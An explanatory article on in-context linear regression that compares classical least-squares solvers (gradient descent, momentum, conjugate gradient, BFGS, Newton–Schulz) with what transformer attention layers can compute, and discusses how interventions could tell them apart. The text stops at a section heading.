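# Which classical optimizers can a transformer's forward pass carry out, and how could we tell?

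## What does it mean to say that a forward pass runs an optimizer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one per token (in text, a word or part of a word), and processes them through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. A forward pass uses the weights without changing them.

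An optimizer is a procedure that starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to reduce some measure of error. Engineers use optimizers such as gradient descent to train networks. Since 2022, some researchers have argued that a trained transformer also runs an optimizer inside its forward pass, on the data in its prompt.

The behaviour behind this idea is in-context learning, in which a model fits a task from examples in its prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then gives "chien"; a language model continues with "dog". The weights stay fixed, so any fitting has to happen in the activations, the vectors that the layers compute.

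Each position in the sequence has a vector, called the residual stream, that persists from layer to layer. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on reverse-engineering transformers, each attention or MLP layer takes a linear projection of this stream as input and adds a linear projection of its result back to the stream. An MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. For position j, attention computes a query vector q_j, and for every position i that j can attend to, it computes a key k_i and a value v_i. All three are linear functions of the stream. A softmax turns the dot products q_j·k_i into positive weights that sum to one, and position j receives the weighted average of the values.

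Much of the theory drops the softmax. Linear attention adds the plain sum of (q_j·k_i)v_i, and since each term multiplies three linear functions of the input, the layer's output is a cubic polynomial of that input. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, defends this simplification by arguing that it makes the algebra tractable while training behaves much as it does in full transformers. It also cites experiments in which one linear head matches or outperforms two softmax heads on regression. Working language models mostly keep the softmax, so a theorem about linear attention does not automatically apply to them.

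### The test task

It is hard to identify an algorithm from a model's translations, because nobody can write down the rule that links French to English and the task may have appeared in the model's training data. Garg and colleagues used linear regression instead. For each prompt, they drew a new hidden weight vector w and inputs x_1, …, x_k from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, and set y_i = w·x_i without noise. The prompt is the sequence x_1, y_1, …, x_k, y_k, x_query, and the model has to output w·x_query.

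Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, using 64 prompts per step. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, its error fell about as fast as that of least squares, the best possible estimator here. With 20 examples, least squares is exact, but the transformer had a normalized squared error of 0.02. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006. Memorization cannot explain these results, because training included 32 million weight vectors, and they calculated that predicting with the best of these would leave an error of about 0.2.

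Papers lay out the prompt differently, and the layout affects how one counts layers. Garg and colleagues gave x_i and y_i separate tokens, padding the label with zeros. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, mostly put each pair (x_i, y_i) into one token and the query into another as (x_query, 0). When they switched to separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Their evidence suggests that the first layer is used to copy each label next to its input.

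### Least squares in two dimensions

Let X hold one example per row and let y hold the labels. Least squares chooses the w that minimizes ½‖Xw − y‖². The gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is Sw − Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how fast the gradient changes as w moves, and for this loss it equals S everywhere. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = S⁻¹Xᵀy whenever S has an inverse. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse and many choices of w fit perfectly, so the usual convention is to take the shortest.

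Suppose the hidden w is (1, 1) and the prompt holds two examples, x_1 = (3, 0) with label 3 and x_2 = (0, 1) with label 1. Then S is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and Xᵀy = (9, 1). Gradient descent from zero with step size 0.2 moves first to (1.8, 0.2), which is too far in the first coordinate and well short in the second. The second step gives (0.36, 0.36). The error in each coordinate shrinks by a fifth per step, so it takes 21 steps in total to come within one percent of the answer.

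No other fixed step size does better in the worst case. A larger one makes the first coordinate overshoot more, and a smaller one slows the second. The condition number κ measures this trade-off as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest, here κ(S) = 9. Some authors instead quote the condition number of X, which is the square root of κ(S), here κ(X) = 3.

A preconditioner is a matrix P that rescales the gradient before the step, so that w becomes w − P(Sw − Xᵀy). If P is S⁻¹, with entries 1/9 and 1, the first step lands on (1, 1), but this P suits only this prompt. A transformer could store a fixed preconditioner in its weights, one matrix that works tolerably for the typical prompt. Or it could compute a prompt-dependent preconditioner from the examples it is given, as Newton-like methods do. Much of the dispute over what transformers compute is about which kind they have.

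### Layers as iterations

An iterative solver repeatedly adds corrections to its current estimate, much as each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream. In this analogy, the residual stream holds the estimate and each layer corresponds to an iteration, so a network of L layers would perform roughly L iterations.

The network has to keep track of its estimate between steps, but it can do so without storing w. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that changing the weights has the same effect on the loss as shifting the labels in the opposite direction. In the example above, the first estimate (1.8, 0.2) predicts 5.4 and 0.2 on the two inputs. Subtracting these predictions from the labels 3 and 1 leaves residuals of −2.4 and 0.8. The residuals and the inputs are enough to compute the next gradient step. A layer can therefore take a step by overwriting the tokens' label slots, which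 attention is well suited to do.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, treat layer ℓ as step k of a candidate solver. They fit a separate readout, a linear map from activations to a prediction, for every layer and compare the predictions with the solver's iterates. The architecture doesn't guarantee one iteration per layer. A layer might do several, or use its capacity for bookkeeping. Ordinary transformers also have different weights in each layer, whereas a textbook solver repeats one rule.

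Three papers from the second half of 2022 started this line of research. Garg and colleagues supplied the task and showed that transformers do well on it. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) examined how they do it, proving that transformers can carry out gradient descent and closed-form regression, then comparing trained models with textbook predictors. In December, von Oswald and colleagues presented a much smaller construction, in which a single linear attention layer takes a full gradient step, and reported that training produces it. They described the trained network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for an optimizer that emerges inside a learned model.

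### The answer and the route to it

An estimator is a rule that assigns an answer to each dataset. An algorithm is a way of computing it. Least squares is an estimator, and many algorithms compute it. Here are three of them on the two-example prompt:

| After step | Gradient descent, step size 0.2 | One example at a time | Gradient descent preconditioned by S⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
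| 2 | (0.36, 0.36) | (1, 1) | finished |
| 3 | (1.51, 0.49) | finished | |
| 20 | (0.99, 0.99) | | |

The method in the middle column finds the shortest w that fits the first example, then revises it to fit the second as well. Akyürek and colleagues' closed-form construction uses a scheme of this type, updating the inverse matrix one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula. All three methods move toward (1, 1), but they have no estimate in common before they get there.

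Comparing final answers therefore tells us about the estimator. Akyürek and colleagues note that their main measure, the squared difference between two predictors' outputs, can show agreement regardless of which algorithms produced them. By that measure, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares in eight dimensions, even with fewer than eight examples, where its answers followed the shortest-w convention. With noisy labels, the transformer best matched ridge regression with λ set to its Bayes-optimal value. Ridge regression replaces S with S + λI, which shrinks the estimate.

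We would expect this agreement from training alone. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average label given everything in the prompt, and for Gaussian tasks that average is the ridge answer, or least squares when there is no noise. Any network that trains well will end up close to it, whatever algorithm it runs internally. Agreement at the output is therefore good evidence that training succeeded, but very weak evidence that the network runs gradient descent rather than Newton's method.

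A model's answer to a single query may not be enough to identify even the estimator. In the example, the poor first estimate (1.8, 0.2) predicts exactly 2 for the query (1, 1), which is correct. Akyürek and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both avoid this problem by giving the model many queries with the same set of examples and working out the weight vector implied by its answers.

A transformer may match an optimizer's accuracy while computing its answer another way. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a small trained transformer has an average squared error of 0.000058 on regression with one input variable, comparable to four steps of gradient descent at a step size of 0.5. That error is consistent with the transformer running those four steps, but its two layers seem too few to do so by the known construction.

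### Express, learn, use

"Transformers do gradient descent" can mean three things, which need different evidence.

To say that a transformer can *express* an algorithm means that some setting of its weights would run it. Constructing such weights proves the claim. Akyürek and colleagues showed that a vector width proportional to d, the number of input dimensions, suffices for gradient descent, and a width proportional to d² suffices for their closed-form update. They noted that these bounds concern what a transformer can implement, "though not necessarily learn". In their experiments, trained models came close to ridge-like answers in 16 dimensions at a width of about 32, far below 16² = 256, so the models had presumably learned a method that needs less width than the closed-form construction. A construction proves that a certain size is enough, but a smaller network might still run the same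 algorithm in another way. Ruling out a solver for a given network requires a proof that no setting of its weights would run it.

A model *learns* an algorithm when training arrives at such weights. The clearest evidence comes from inspecting them. For a single linear attention layer, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained weights matched their gradient-descent construction after a simple rescaling, and that averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Other small models learn other algorithms. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) trained a two-layer network of width four on one-variable regression. The training target was the least-squares answer itself, and a penalty favoured sparse weights. The network mainly used the closed-form solution. It performed the necessary division with layer normalization,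 which rescales a vector by its own spread and is absent from purely linear attention models.

A transformer trained to imitate one algorithm can learn a different one. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies logistic regression, the counterpart of least squares for yes-or-no labels. It shows theoretically that a one-layer transformer trained to imitate the outputs of plain gradient descent converges to a normalized variant instead.

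A model *uses* an algorithm when its predictions depend on that computation. Decoding a quantity from the activations is not enough to show this, because the quantity may be present without affecting the output. The natural test is to intervene by running the network on prompts A and B and copying the part of the state that supposedly holds the current estimate from A's run into B's. If the remaining layers perform gradient descent, they should continue from A's estimate using B's examples, and the result should match gradient descent calculated explicitly from that estimate on those examples.

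In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) turn this into a general account of when a physical system implements a computation. The system's states must translate into the algorithm's variables in such a way that interventions on the two have matching effects. They also stress that a computation can be described at several levels of detail. Stochastic gradient descent is a broad family, the Adam optimizer is more specific, and Adam with a given learning rate is more specific still. Two groups can therefore disagree about whether a transformer "does gradient descent" only because one counts a preconditioned version and the other doesn't.

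The result of an intervention test depends on what kind of translation is allowed between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. It also reported a perfect intervention score on a language task for models with random weights. The usual remedy was to allow only linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not fully protect the test. A fitted linear map can combine a direction that only tracks some property of the input with an unrelated direction that steers the output, and together they look like a variable the network uses. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient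 for a faithful account. For regression, a successful transplant of the estimate should therefore count as stronger evidence when its location was predicted in advance, say from the weights, than when it was found by a search.

### What regression offers and what it leaves out

Linear regression suits these questions because the best estimator has a formula, and every candidate solver can be written down exactly and run on the same prompts as the network. Experimenters can also generate as many prompts as they like, including ones on which the solvers give different predictions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, adds that the task is less trivial than it looks. The prediction is linear in the query, but the inverse of S makes it a complicated function of the examples, so a network that succeeds has to compute a new estimator for each prompt.

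Unlike ordinary language models, the networks in these experiments are small and train only on regression, often without noise and with inputs spread evenly in all directions. Their problems all come from a family fixed in training, whereas a language model given a short prompt must first infer the kind of task. Zhao points out that many rules can fit the same few examples and disagree about the query, so the answer depends partly on assumptions learned in training. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. To find out whether models trained on text run any of these solvers, we need evidence from those models.

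## How do the classical least-squares solvers differ?

The solvers in this section start from w = 0 and work towards S⁻¹b, where b = Xᵀy. They multiply b repeatedly by S to get Sb, S²b and so on. Each estimate is a weighted sum of b and these vectors, so after k steps it has the form w_k = q(S)b, where q is a polynomial.

A solver's polynomial q determines how much error remains. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the exact answer multiplies b by 1/λ, whereas the solver multiplies it by q(λ), so the fraction of the error left in that direction is p(λ) = 1 − λq(λ). Since p(0) = 1 for any q, the solver has to bring p from 1 down close to zero by the smallest eigenvalue and keep it there up to the largest. A higher degree allows a steeper drop, so speed depends on how fast the degree grows and how well the coefficients suit the eigenvalues.

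From here on, κ means κ(S). We can compare the solvers' speeds by counting the steps each needs to cut the error to a millionth of its starting size. Our example is a prompt whose S has many eigenvalues spread from 1 to 100, so κ = 100 and κ(X) = 10. We measure the error by the length of X(w − S⁻¹b), which numerical analysts call the energy norm. It is the error in the predictions for the prompt's own inputs.

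### Gradient descent and fixed preconditioners

Gradient descent with step size η has the update

w_{k+1} = w_k − η(Sw_k − b).

Subtracting S⁻¹b from both sides shows that each step multiplies the error by I − ηS. After k steps, p(λ) = (1 − ηλ)^k and q has degree k − 1. The best fixed step size is 2/(λ_min + λ_max). With this step size, the errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest and largest eigenvalues both shrink by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. Reaching error ε then takes about ½κ ln(1/ε) steps, usually written without the constant as κ log(1/ε). With eigenvalues from 1 to 100, the factor is 99/101 and gradient descent needs 691 steps.

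A fixed preconditioner P replaces the step size η in the update, so each step multiplies the error by I − PS. The estimate is then a polynomial in PS applied to Pb, and the convergence rate depends on the condition number κ(PS). A network can also store a different matrix for each layer. *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers* (Dutta and Sra, 2024) gives this form for linear attention.

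How much P helps depends on whether prompts have their large and small eigenvalues in the same directions. The P with entries 1/9 and 1 solves the previous section's two-example prompt in one step. On a prompt with the entries of S swapped, from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9, the same P multiplies the error in the second coordinate by −8 at every step, so the estimate diverges. If both prompts are equally likely, the best diagonal P for the worst case is 0.2 times the identity, which reduces the method to gradient descent.

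### Momentum and Chebyshev methods

Momentum adds a multiple of the previous move to each new step:

w_{k+1} = w_k − η(Sw_k − b) + β(w_k − w_{k−1}).

With η and β fixed, this is Polyak's heavy-ball method. Each step multiplies by S once, so the degree still grows by one per step, but the coefficients are better.

The best coefficients for a known range of eigenvalues come from Chebyshev polynomials. Among all polynomials of degree k that equal 1 at zero, the suitably scaled Chebyshev polynomial has the smallest maximum absolute value between λ_min and λ_max. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) derives the corresponding solver, the Chebyshev semi-iterative method. It has the same form as the momentum update, but η and β change with k and depend only on k, λ_min and λ_max. As k grows, they converge to the heavy-ball values.

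The Chebyshev method's error after k steps is at most 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^k times the starting error, so the number of steps needed grows as √κ log(1/ε). In our example the factor is 9/11, and the method needs 73 steps. Heavy-ball takes 95 steps if it uses the step size η = 4/121 and momentum β = 81/121 from the start, with no momentum at the first step. It takes longer because the fixed coefficients let some errors grow before they shrink.

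*Super-Acceleration with Cyclical Step-sizes* (2021) points out that, for a number of steps fixed in advance, gradient descent can reach the same Chebyshev polynomial, and so the same speed, without momentum. Each step uses a different step size, the reciprocal of one of the polynomial's roots. Varying the step size also helps on the two-example prompt, where a step of size 1/9 removes the error in the first coordinate and a step of size 1 then removes the error in the second, whereas a fixed step size of 0.2 needed 21 steps to come within one percent.

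An ordinary transformer could store such a list of step sizes, with one in each layer's weights. So convergence at a √κ rate doesn't show that a network keeps track of its previous steps.

### Conjugate gradient

Chebyshev coefficients suit a whole range of eigenvalues. Conjugate gradient computes its coefficients for the problem at hand. It keeps a residual r_k = b − Sw_k and a search direction u_k, both equal to b at the start, and each step does the following:

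- α_k = (r_k·r_k)/(u_k·Su_k)
- w_{k+1} = w_k + α_k u_k
- r_{k+1} = r_k − α_k Su_k
- β_k = (r_{k+1}·r_{k+1})/(r_k·r_k)
- u_{k+1} = r_{k+1} + β_k u_k

Bridson (2007), in *Notes for CS542G (Congugate Gradient for Linear Systems)*, motivates conjugate gradient by comparing it with steepest descent. Steepest descent is gradient descent with an exact line search, so each step uses the step size that lowers the loss most along the current gradient. It still needs on the order of κ steps in the worst case, because it zigzags, repeating nearly the same directions. Conjugate gradient instead finds the best point in the span of all the gradients so far. Its directions are "conjugate", meaning that u_i·Su_j = 0 for i ≠ j, so a step along a new direction doesn't undo progress along earlier ones. Because of this property, the method only has to store the latest direction.

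After k steps, the conjugate gradient estimate w_k has the smallest energy-norm error of any combination of b, Sb, …, S^{k−1}b. These combinations form a Krylov subspace. The Chebyshev estimate after k steps is one of them, so conjugate gradient's energy-norm error is never larger, and it needs at most 73 steps in our example. On the two-example prompt, the first step reaches about (1.011, 0.112) and the second reaches (1, 1).

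In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient also finishes within d steps, where d is the number of input dimensions, because by then the subspace it searches contains the solution. With the 20 input dimensions that Garg and colleagues used in the test task, it takes at most 20 steps, however badly conditioned the prompt is. If the prompt has only seven examples, it takes at most seven steps.

### Clustered eigenvalues

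The limit is often lower still. Bridson notes that a problem with only m distinct eigenvalues takes at most m steps. This is because conjugate gradient finds the best polynomial for the eigenvalues of S, and a polynomial of degree m can be zero at all m of them.

Suppose every eigenvalue of S is either 1 or 100. The condition number is still 100, and this spectrum is the worst case for most solvers other than conjugate gradient. Gradient descent still needs 691 steps and the Chebyshev method 73, but conjugate gradient needs only two. Looser clusters also help conjugate gradient. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the others lie between 1 and 4, one root of its polynomial can cancel the outlier. The remaining problem has a condition number of 4, so conjugate gradient needs at most 15 steps.

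We can therefore tell the two methods apart by comparing prompts with the same κ but different eigenvalue clustering. Gradient descent should take equally long on both in the worst case, while conjugate gradient should be much faster on the clustered one. Inputs drawn at random from a Gaussian almost never produce repeated eigenvalues, so an experimenter has to construct prompts that have them, for example by using mutually orthogonal inputs of only two lengths. The eigenvalues should also not be ones that were especially common in training, because a network trained on prompts whose eigenvalues were always 1 and 100 could store the step sizes 1/100 and 1 and finish in two steps without computing any coefficients from the prompt.

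Clustering also affects the shape of error curves. Gradient descent removes a constant fraction of the error per step once the slowest directions dominate. Conjugate gradient often speeds up, because it resolves the extreme eigenvalues early, which leaves a better-conditioned problem. Bridson describes this as superlinear convergence. An error curve that bends downwards on a logarithmic plot therefore does not by itself show that a network runs a Newton-like method.

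### BFGS and L-BFGS

Newton's method would multiply the gradient by S⁻¹ and arrive in one step, but computing S⁻¹ is the whole difficulty. Quasi-Newton methods build up an approximation from the gradients they meet along the way. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, can keep a matrix B_k that approximates S. It finds a direction u_k by solving B_k u_k = −(Sw_k − b), moves along it, and then updates the matrix:

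B_{k+1} = B_k − (B_k u_k u_kᵀ B_k)/(u_kᵀ B_k u_k) + (S u_k u_kᵀ S)/(u_kᵀ S u_k).

The subtracted term removes the old matrix's curvature estimate along u_k, and the added term puts in the true curvature. The method gets Su_k without needing S by dividing the change in the gradient by the step length. Many versions store an approximation of S⁻¹ instead, which avoids solving a linear system at each step.

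On least-squares problems, BFGS with exact line search and the identity as its starting matrix produces the same estimates as conjugate gradient. *The conjugate gradient method with various viewpoints* (2019) suggests that Nazareth may have been the first to notice this. Forsgren and Odland (2014) explain why in *On the connection between the conjugate gradient method and quasi-Newton methods*. At each step, the two methods' search directions lie in the same Krylov subspace and are conjugate to all earlier directions. Only one line satisfies both conditions, so exact line search takes both methods to the same point.

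On the two-example prompt, BFGS and conjugate gradient both go first to (1.011, 0.112). By then BFGS has a matrix very close to S, with 9.000 and 0.989 on the diagonal and 0.001 elsewhere. Conjugate gradient has no such matrix, but both methods reach (1, 1) at the next step, so an observer who saw only the estimates couldn't tell which method had produced them.

Forsgren and Odland prove the result for Broyden's whole one-parameter family of updates, which includes BFGS. The formula that Fu and colleagues print for BFGS is the older update of Davidon, Fletcher and Powell, but it belongs to the same family, so with exact line search the estimates would be the same. The equivalence fails for general convex functions. It also depends on exact line search, so BFGS with another step-size rule can take a different path, but its error in the energy norm won't be smaller than conjugate gradient's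 after the same number of steps. When BFGS starts from the identity, each step adds only one new power of S, and conjugate gradient already achieves the smallest error possible with those powers.

L-BFGS saves memory by storing only the last m changes in w and in the gradient, and building its approximation of the inverse Hessian from them. Fu and colleagues expect it to converge more slowly than full BFGS when m is below d, because it cannot hold a good estimate of the whole inverse. But it need not be slower on quadratics. According to *Finite Newton-Step Generation via Subspace Quasi-Newton Methods for Quadratic Problems* (2024), even memoryless BFGS, which keeps only the latest change, has search directions parallel to those of conjugate gradient under exact line search.

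With exact line search and an identity starting matrix, BFGS and L-BFGS would follow the same path as conjugate gradient. Fu and colleagues nevertheless compare transformers with each solver separately, and report that a trained model converges about as fast as BFGS but faster than conjugate gradient and L-BFGS. The difference between the solvers must come from their implementations, perhaps the step-size rule or the starting matrix.

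### Newton–Schulz iteration

All the solvers so far gain one power of S per step. Newton–Schulz iteration gains many more, because it multiplies matrices by matrices. It applies Newton's idea to the problem of finding the inverse itself:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k, with the estimate w_k = M_k b.

Schulz proposed the iteration in 1933 for invertible matrices. *An iterative method for computing the generalized inverse of an arbitrary matrix* (Ben-Israel, 1965) extended it to matrices without an inverse, such as those that arise when a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions.

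To see how fast it converges, look at I − SM_k, which is zero when M_k is the exact inverse. Substituting the update gives

I − SM_{k+1} = I − 2SM_k + SM_kSM_k = (I − SM_k)².

Each step squares the error matrix. If the iteration starts from M_0 = ηI, the error matrix is I − ηS at the start and (I − ηS)^(2^k) after k steps. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies its error by I − ηS at each step, so its error after 2^k steps contains exactly the same power. It follows that **k steps of Newton–Schulz give the same estimate as 2^k steps of gradient descent**. For our example, with η = 2/101, the largest remaining fraction of the error is:

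| Newton–Schulz steps | Equivalent gradient steps | Fraction of error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.077 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.000036 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000000013 |

Ten steps are enough. The two terms in the rate, log κ + log log(1/ε), come from a slow start and a fast finish. At first, progress along the smallest eigenvalue's direction roughly doubles with each step, so removing half the error there takes about log κ steps. After that, each step squares the remaining error, which doubles the number of correct digits.

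The two methods follow the same path at different speeds, so finding a network's intermediate estimates on this path isn't enough to identify which solver it runs. We also need to know how far along the path each layer moves the estimate, and how far one layer could move it by gradient descent alone.

The identity depends on the starting matrix. Fu and colleagues start from M_0 = αS instead of ηI. The error matrix is then (I − αS²)^(2^k), which corresponds to gradient descent with every gradient multiplied by αS. This follows a different path and converges more slowly, because the condition number of S² is κ². With the best α, our example needs 17 steps instead of 10. Pan and Schreiber, in *An Improved Newton Iteration for the Generalized Inverse of a Matrix*, recommend starting from a multiple of the identity for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, such as S when it is invertible.

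Pan and Schreiber also speed up the iteration by multiplying each new M_k by a scaling factor between 1 and 2, computed from bounds on the eigenvalues. They prove that with this scaling, the error after k steps is a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2^k. The scaled version therefore achieves in k steps what the Chebyshev method achieves in 2^k, and it needs seven steps in our example.

### What counts as a step

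Newton–Schulz takes few steps, but each step requires two products of d × d matrices, while a gradient step requires only one product of S with a vector. In 20 dimensions, not counting the work of forming S, ten Newton–Schulz steps take about 160,000 multiplications and 691 gradient steps take about 276,000. Twenty steps of conjugate gradient take about 8,000, plus a small number for the vector operations. Pan and Schreiber acknowledge that Newton–Schulz requires many multiplications, but recommend it because parallel computers multiply matrices efficiently.

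What counts as one step is also partly a matter of definition. Stotsky (2022), in *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations*, describes variants that raise the error matrix to the nth power at each step instead of squaring it. One step of the eighth-order variant equals three ordinary Newton–Schulz steps, and both take six matrix products. If a network's layer makes as much progress as three Newton–Schulz steps, we could equally say that it runs one step of the eighth-order method.

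A solver can also approximate S⁻¹ for each prompt without Newton–Schulz's speed. Stotsky describes an older iteration by Durand:

M_k = (I − ηS)M_{k−1} + ηI.

Each step uses one matrix product and multiplies the error matrix by only one factor of I − ηS, as in gradient descent. So finding an estimate of the inverse inside a network would show that the network has a prompt-dependent preconditioner, but not that it converges at Newton's rate.

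Newton–Schulz can also be combined with gradient steps. Stotsky does this by using the current M_k as a preconditioner, and notes that one can stop updating M_k after several steps to save work. In our example, five Newton–Schulz steps followed by 22 preconditioned gradient steps reach the target. Dutta and Sra consider GD++, in which a layer also transforms the inputs, a similar method because it resembles truncating a series for the inverse after a few terms.

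Newton–Schulz can lose precision on short prompts. When S has no inverse, rounding errors in the directions that the examples don't cover double at every step. Pan and Schreiber call this mild instability. In their test on a 6 × 6 matrix of rank four, the iteration converged in 17 steps but lost four digits of precision.

### Linearity in the labels

If the inputs X stay fixed and only the labels y change, gradient descent multiplies y by a fixed matrix, with or without a fixed preconditioner. So do the momentum and Chebyshev methods and Newton–Schulz. Their step sizes may depend on X, but as long as they don't depend on y, the estimate is linear in y. Bridson classes steepest descent and conjugate gradient as nonlinear in the right-hand side b, because they compute their step sizes from the residual, which contains the labels. BFGS with line search is nonlinear for the same reason.

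The two-example prompt gives a simple test. Split its labels (3, 1) into (3, 0) and (0, 1), run one step on each, and add the results:

| Labels | Gradient descent, step size 0.2 | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| Sum of the two estimates | (1.8, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 1) in a single run | (1.8, 0.2) | (1.011, 0.112) |

For gradient descent, the sum of the runs on the two halves of the problem agrees with the single run on the whole problem. For conjugate gradient, the sum is far off, because each half involves only one eigenvector and takes one step, while the whole problem takes two.

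Doubling all the labels would not reveal the difference, because the scale of y cancels out of conjugate gradient's coefficients, which are ratios, and its estimate doubles just as a linear method's does. The test must also use estimates from before convergence, since every solver here converges to S⁻¹Xᵀy, which is linear in y. A trained transformer's final answer is therefore poorly suited to the test.

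At an intermediate layer, a network that runs gradient descent only approximately will violate the sum rule a little, because softmax attention and MLPs are nonlinear. Evidence for conjugate gradient would therefore have to be a violation of the size and direction that its formulas predict. Steepest descent could also produce a large violation, though the two methods differ from the second step on.

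Dutta and Sra point out that conjugate gradient computes a new step size and a new β for every problem, whereas the memory-augmented networks they train use one learned set of coefficients for all prompts. With shared coefficients, the conjugate gradient update becomes a momentum method whose coefficients vary from layer to layer. Unlike conjugate gradient, this method is linear in y and is not guaranteed to finish in two steps when S has two distinct eigenvalues.

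The table below compares the solvers. Memory means the numbers a solver carries from one step to the next for each prompt, apart from the examples. The number of changes L-BFGS keeps is m. The entries for BFGS and L-BFGS assume that both use exact line search and start from the identity matrix.

| Solver | Steps to reach error ε, up to a constant | Degree of the polynomial after k steps | Linear in y before convergence? | Memory |
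|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | κ log(1/ε) | k − 1 | Yes | d |
| Gradient descent with fixed P | κ(PS) log(1/ε) | k − 1, in PS | Yes | d, with P in the weights |
| Heavy ball, Chebyshev | √κ log(1/ε) | k − 1 | Yes | 2d |
| Conjugate gradient | √κ log(1/ε) at worst; at most one step per distinct eigenvalue | k − 1 | No | 3d |
| BFGS | Same as conjugate gradient | k − 1 | No | About d² |
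| L-BFGS | Same as conjugate gradient | k − 1 | No | About 2md |
| Newton–Schulz from ηI | log κ + log log(1/ε) | 2^k − 1 | Yes | d² |

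## Can attention layers run gradient descent and its accelerated forms?

One linear attention layer can take an exact gradient step on the prompt's least-squares loss. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this by writing down the weights. They used the layout with one token per pair (x_i, y_i). With n examples, and every matrix split into an input block and a label block, a step from w = 0 needs these weights:

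- W_K and W_Q both have the identity in the input block and zeros elsewhere, so a token's key and query vectors are just its input.
- W_V has −1 in the label block and zeros elsewhere, so a token's value is minus its label.
- P, the matrix that projects the result back into the stream, is η/n times the identity, where η is the step size.

With these weights, the layer adds −(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j) to the label slot of token j. One gradient descent step from zero gives w_1 = (η/n)Xᵀy, so the added amount is −w_1·x_j. Each example's label becomes its residual, and the query's label slot, which started at zero, now holds minus the prediction, so its sign must be flipped at the end. Starting from some other w_0 requires putting w_0 into the lower left block of W_V, which changes the values to w_0·x_i − y_i.

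We can check this on the two-example prompt from the earlier sections, adding the query (1, 2), whose correct answer is 3. We keep the step size η/n at 0.2.

| Token | Dot products with x_1 and x_2 | Change in label slot | Label slot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), label 3 | 9 and 0 | 0.2 × (−27) = −5.4 | −2.4 |
| (0, 1), label 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Query (1, 2), slot 0 | 3 and 2 | 0.2 × (−9 − 2) = −2.2 | −2.2 |

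The first layer and the first gradient descent estimate, (1.8, 0.2), both predict 2.2. A second layer with the same weights uses the residuals to update the query's slot to −2.2 + 0.2 × (3 × 2.4 − 2 × 0.8) = −1.08, which corresponds to a prediction of 1.08. The second gradient descent estimate, (0.36, 0.36), also predicts 1.08.

The construction leaves the query out of the keys and values. This makes no difference in the first layer, where the query's value is zero. In the second layer its value is −2.2, so without the exclusion the query would count as a third example.

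Softmax attention cannot copy this step exactly, because its weights are always positive and sum to one, while dot products between inputs can have either sign. For small scores z, e^z is close to 1 + z, so the output contains roughly the right term plus an unwanted constant. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head did not match a gradient step in their experiments, but showed that a second head can approximately subtract the constant.

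### A matrix in each layer

The identity matrix in the keys and queries is only one choice. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, put a matrix A_ℓ in its place in layer ℓ, so that attention compares inputs by x_i·A_ℓx_j. They proved that L such layers compute

w_{ℓ+1} = w_ℓ − (1/n) A_ℓ (Sw_ℓ − Xᵀy), starting from w_0 = 0.

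Von Oswald and colleagues' layer is the case A_ℓ = ηI. In general, A_ℓ is a preconditioner that rescales the gradient. It can differ between layers, but it is the same for every prompt because it is part of the weights.

A matrix that solves the two-example prompt in one step therefore fails when the entries of S are swapped. To handle both prompts in one layer, the network would have to compute its preconditioner from the examples, which this form does not allow.

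The form does allow some acceleration. If each layer uses a different multiple of the identity, the network can apply the Chebyshev step sizes described earlier and reach the √κ(S) rate without any memory.

### What training finds in one layer

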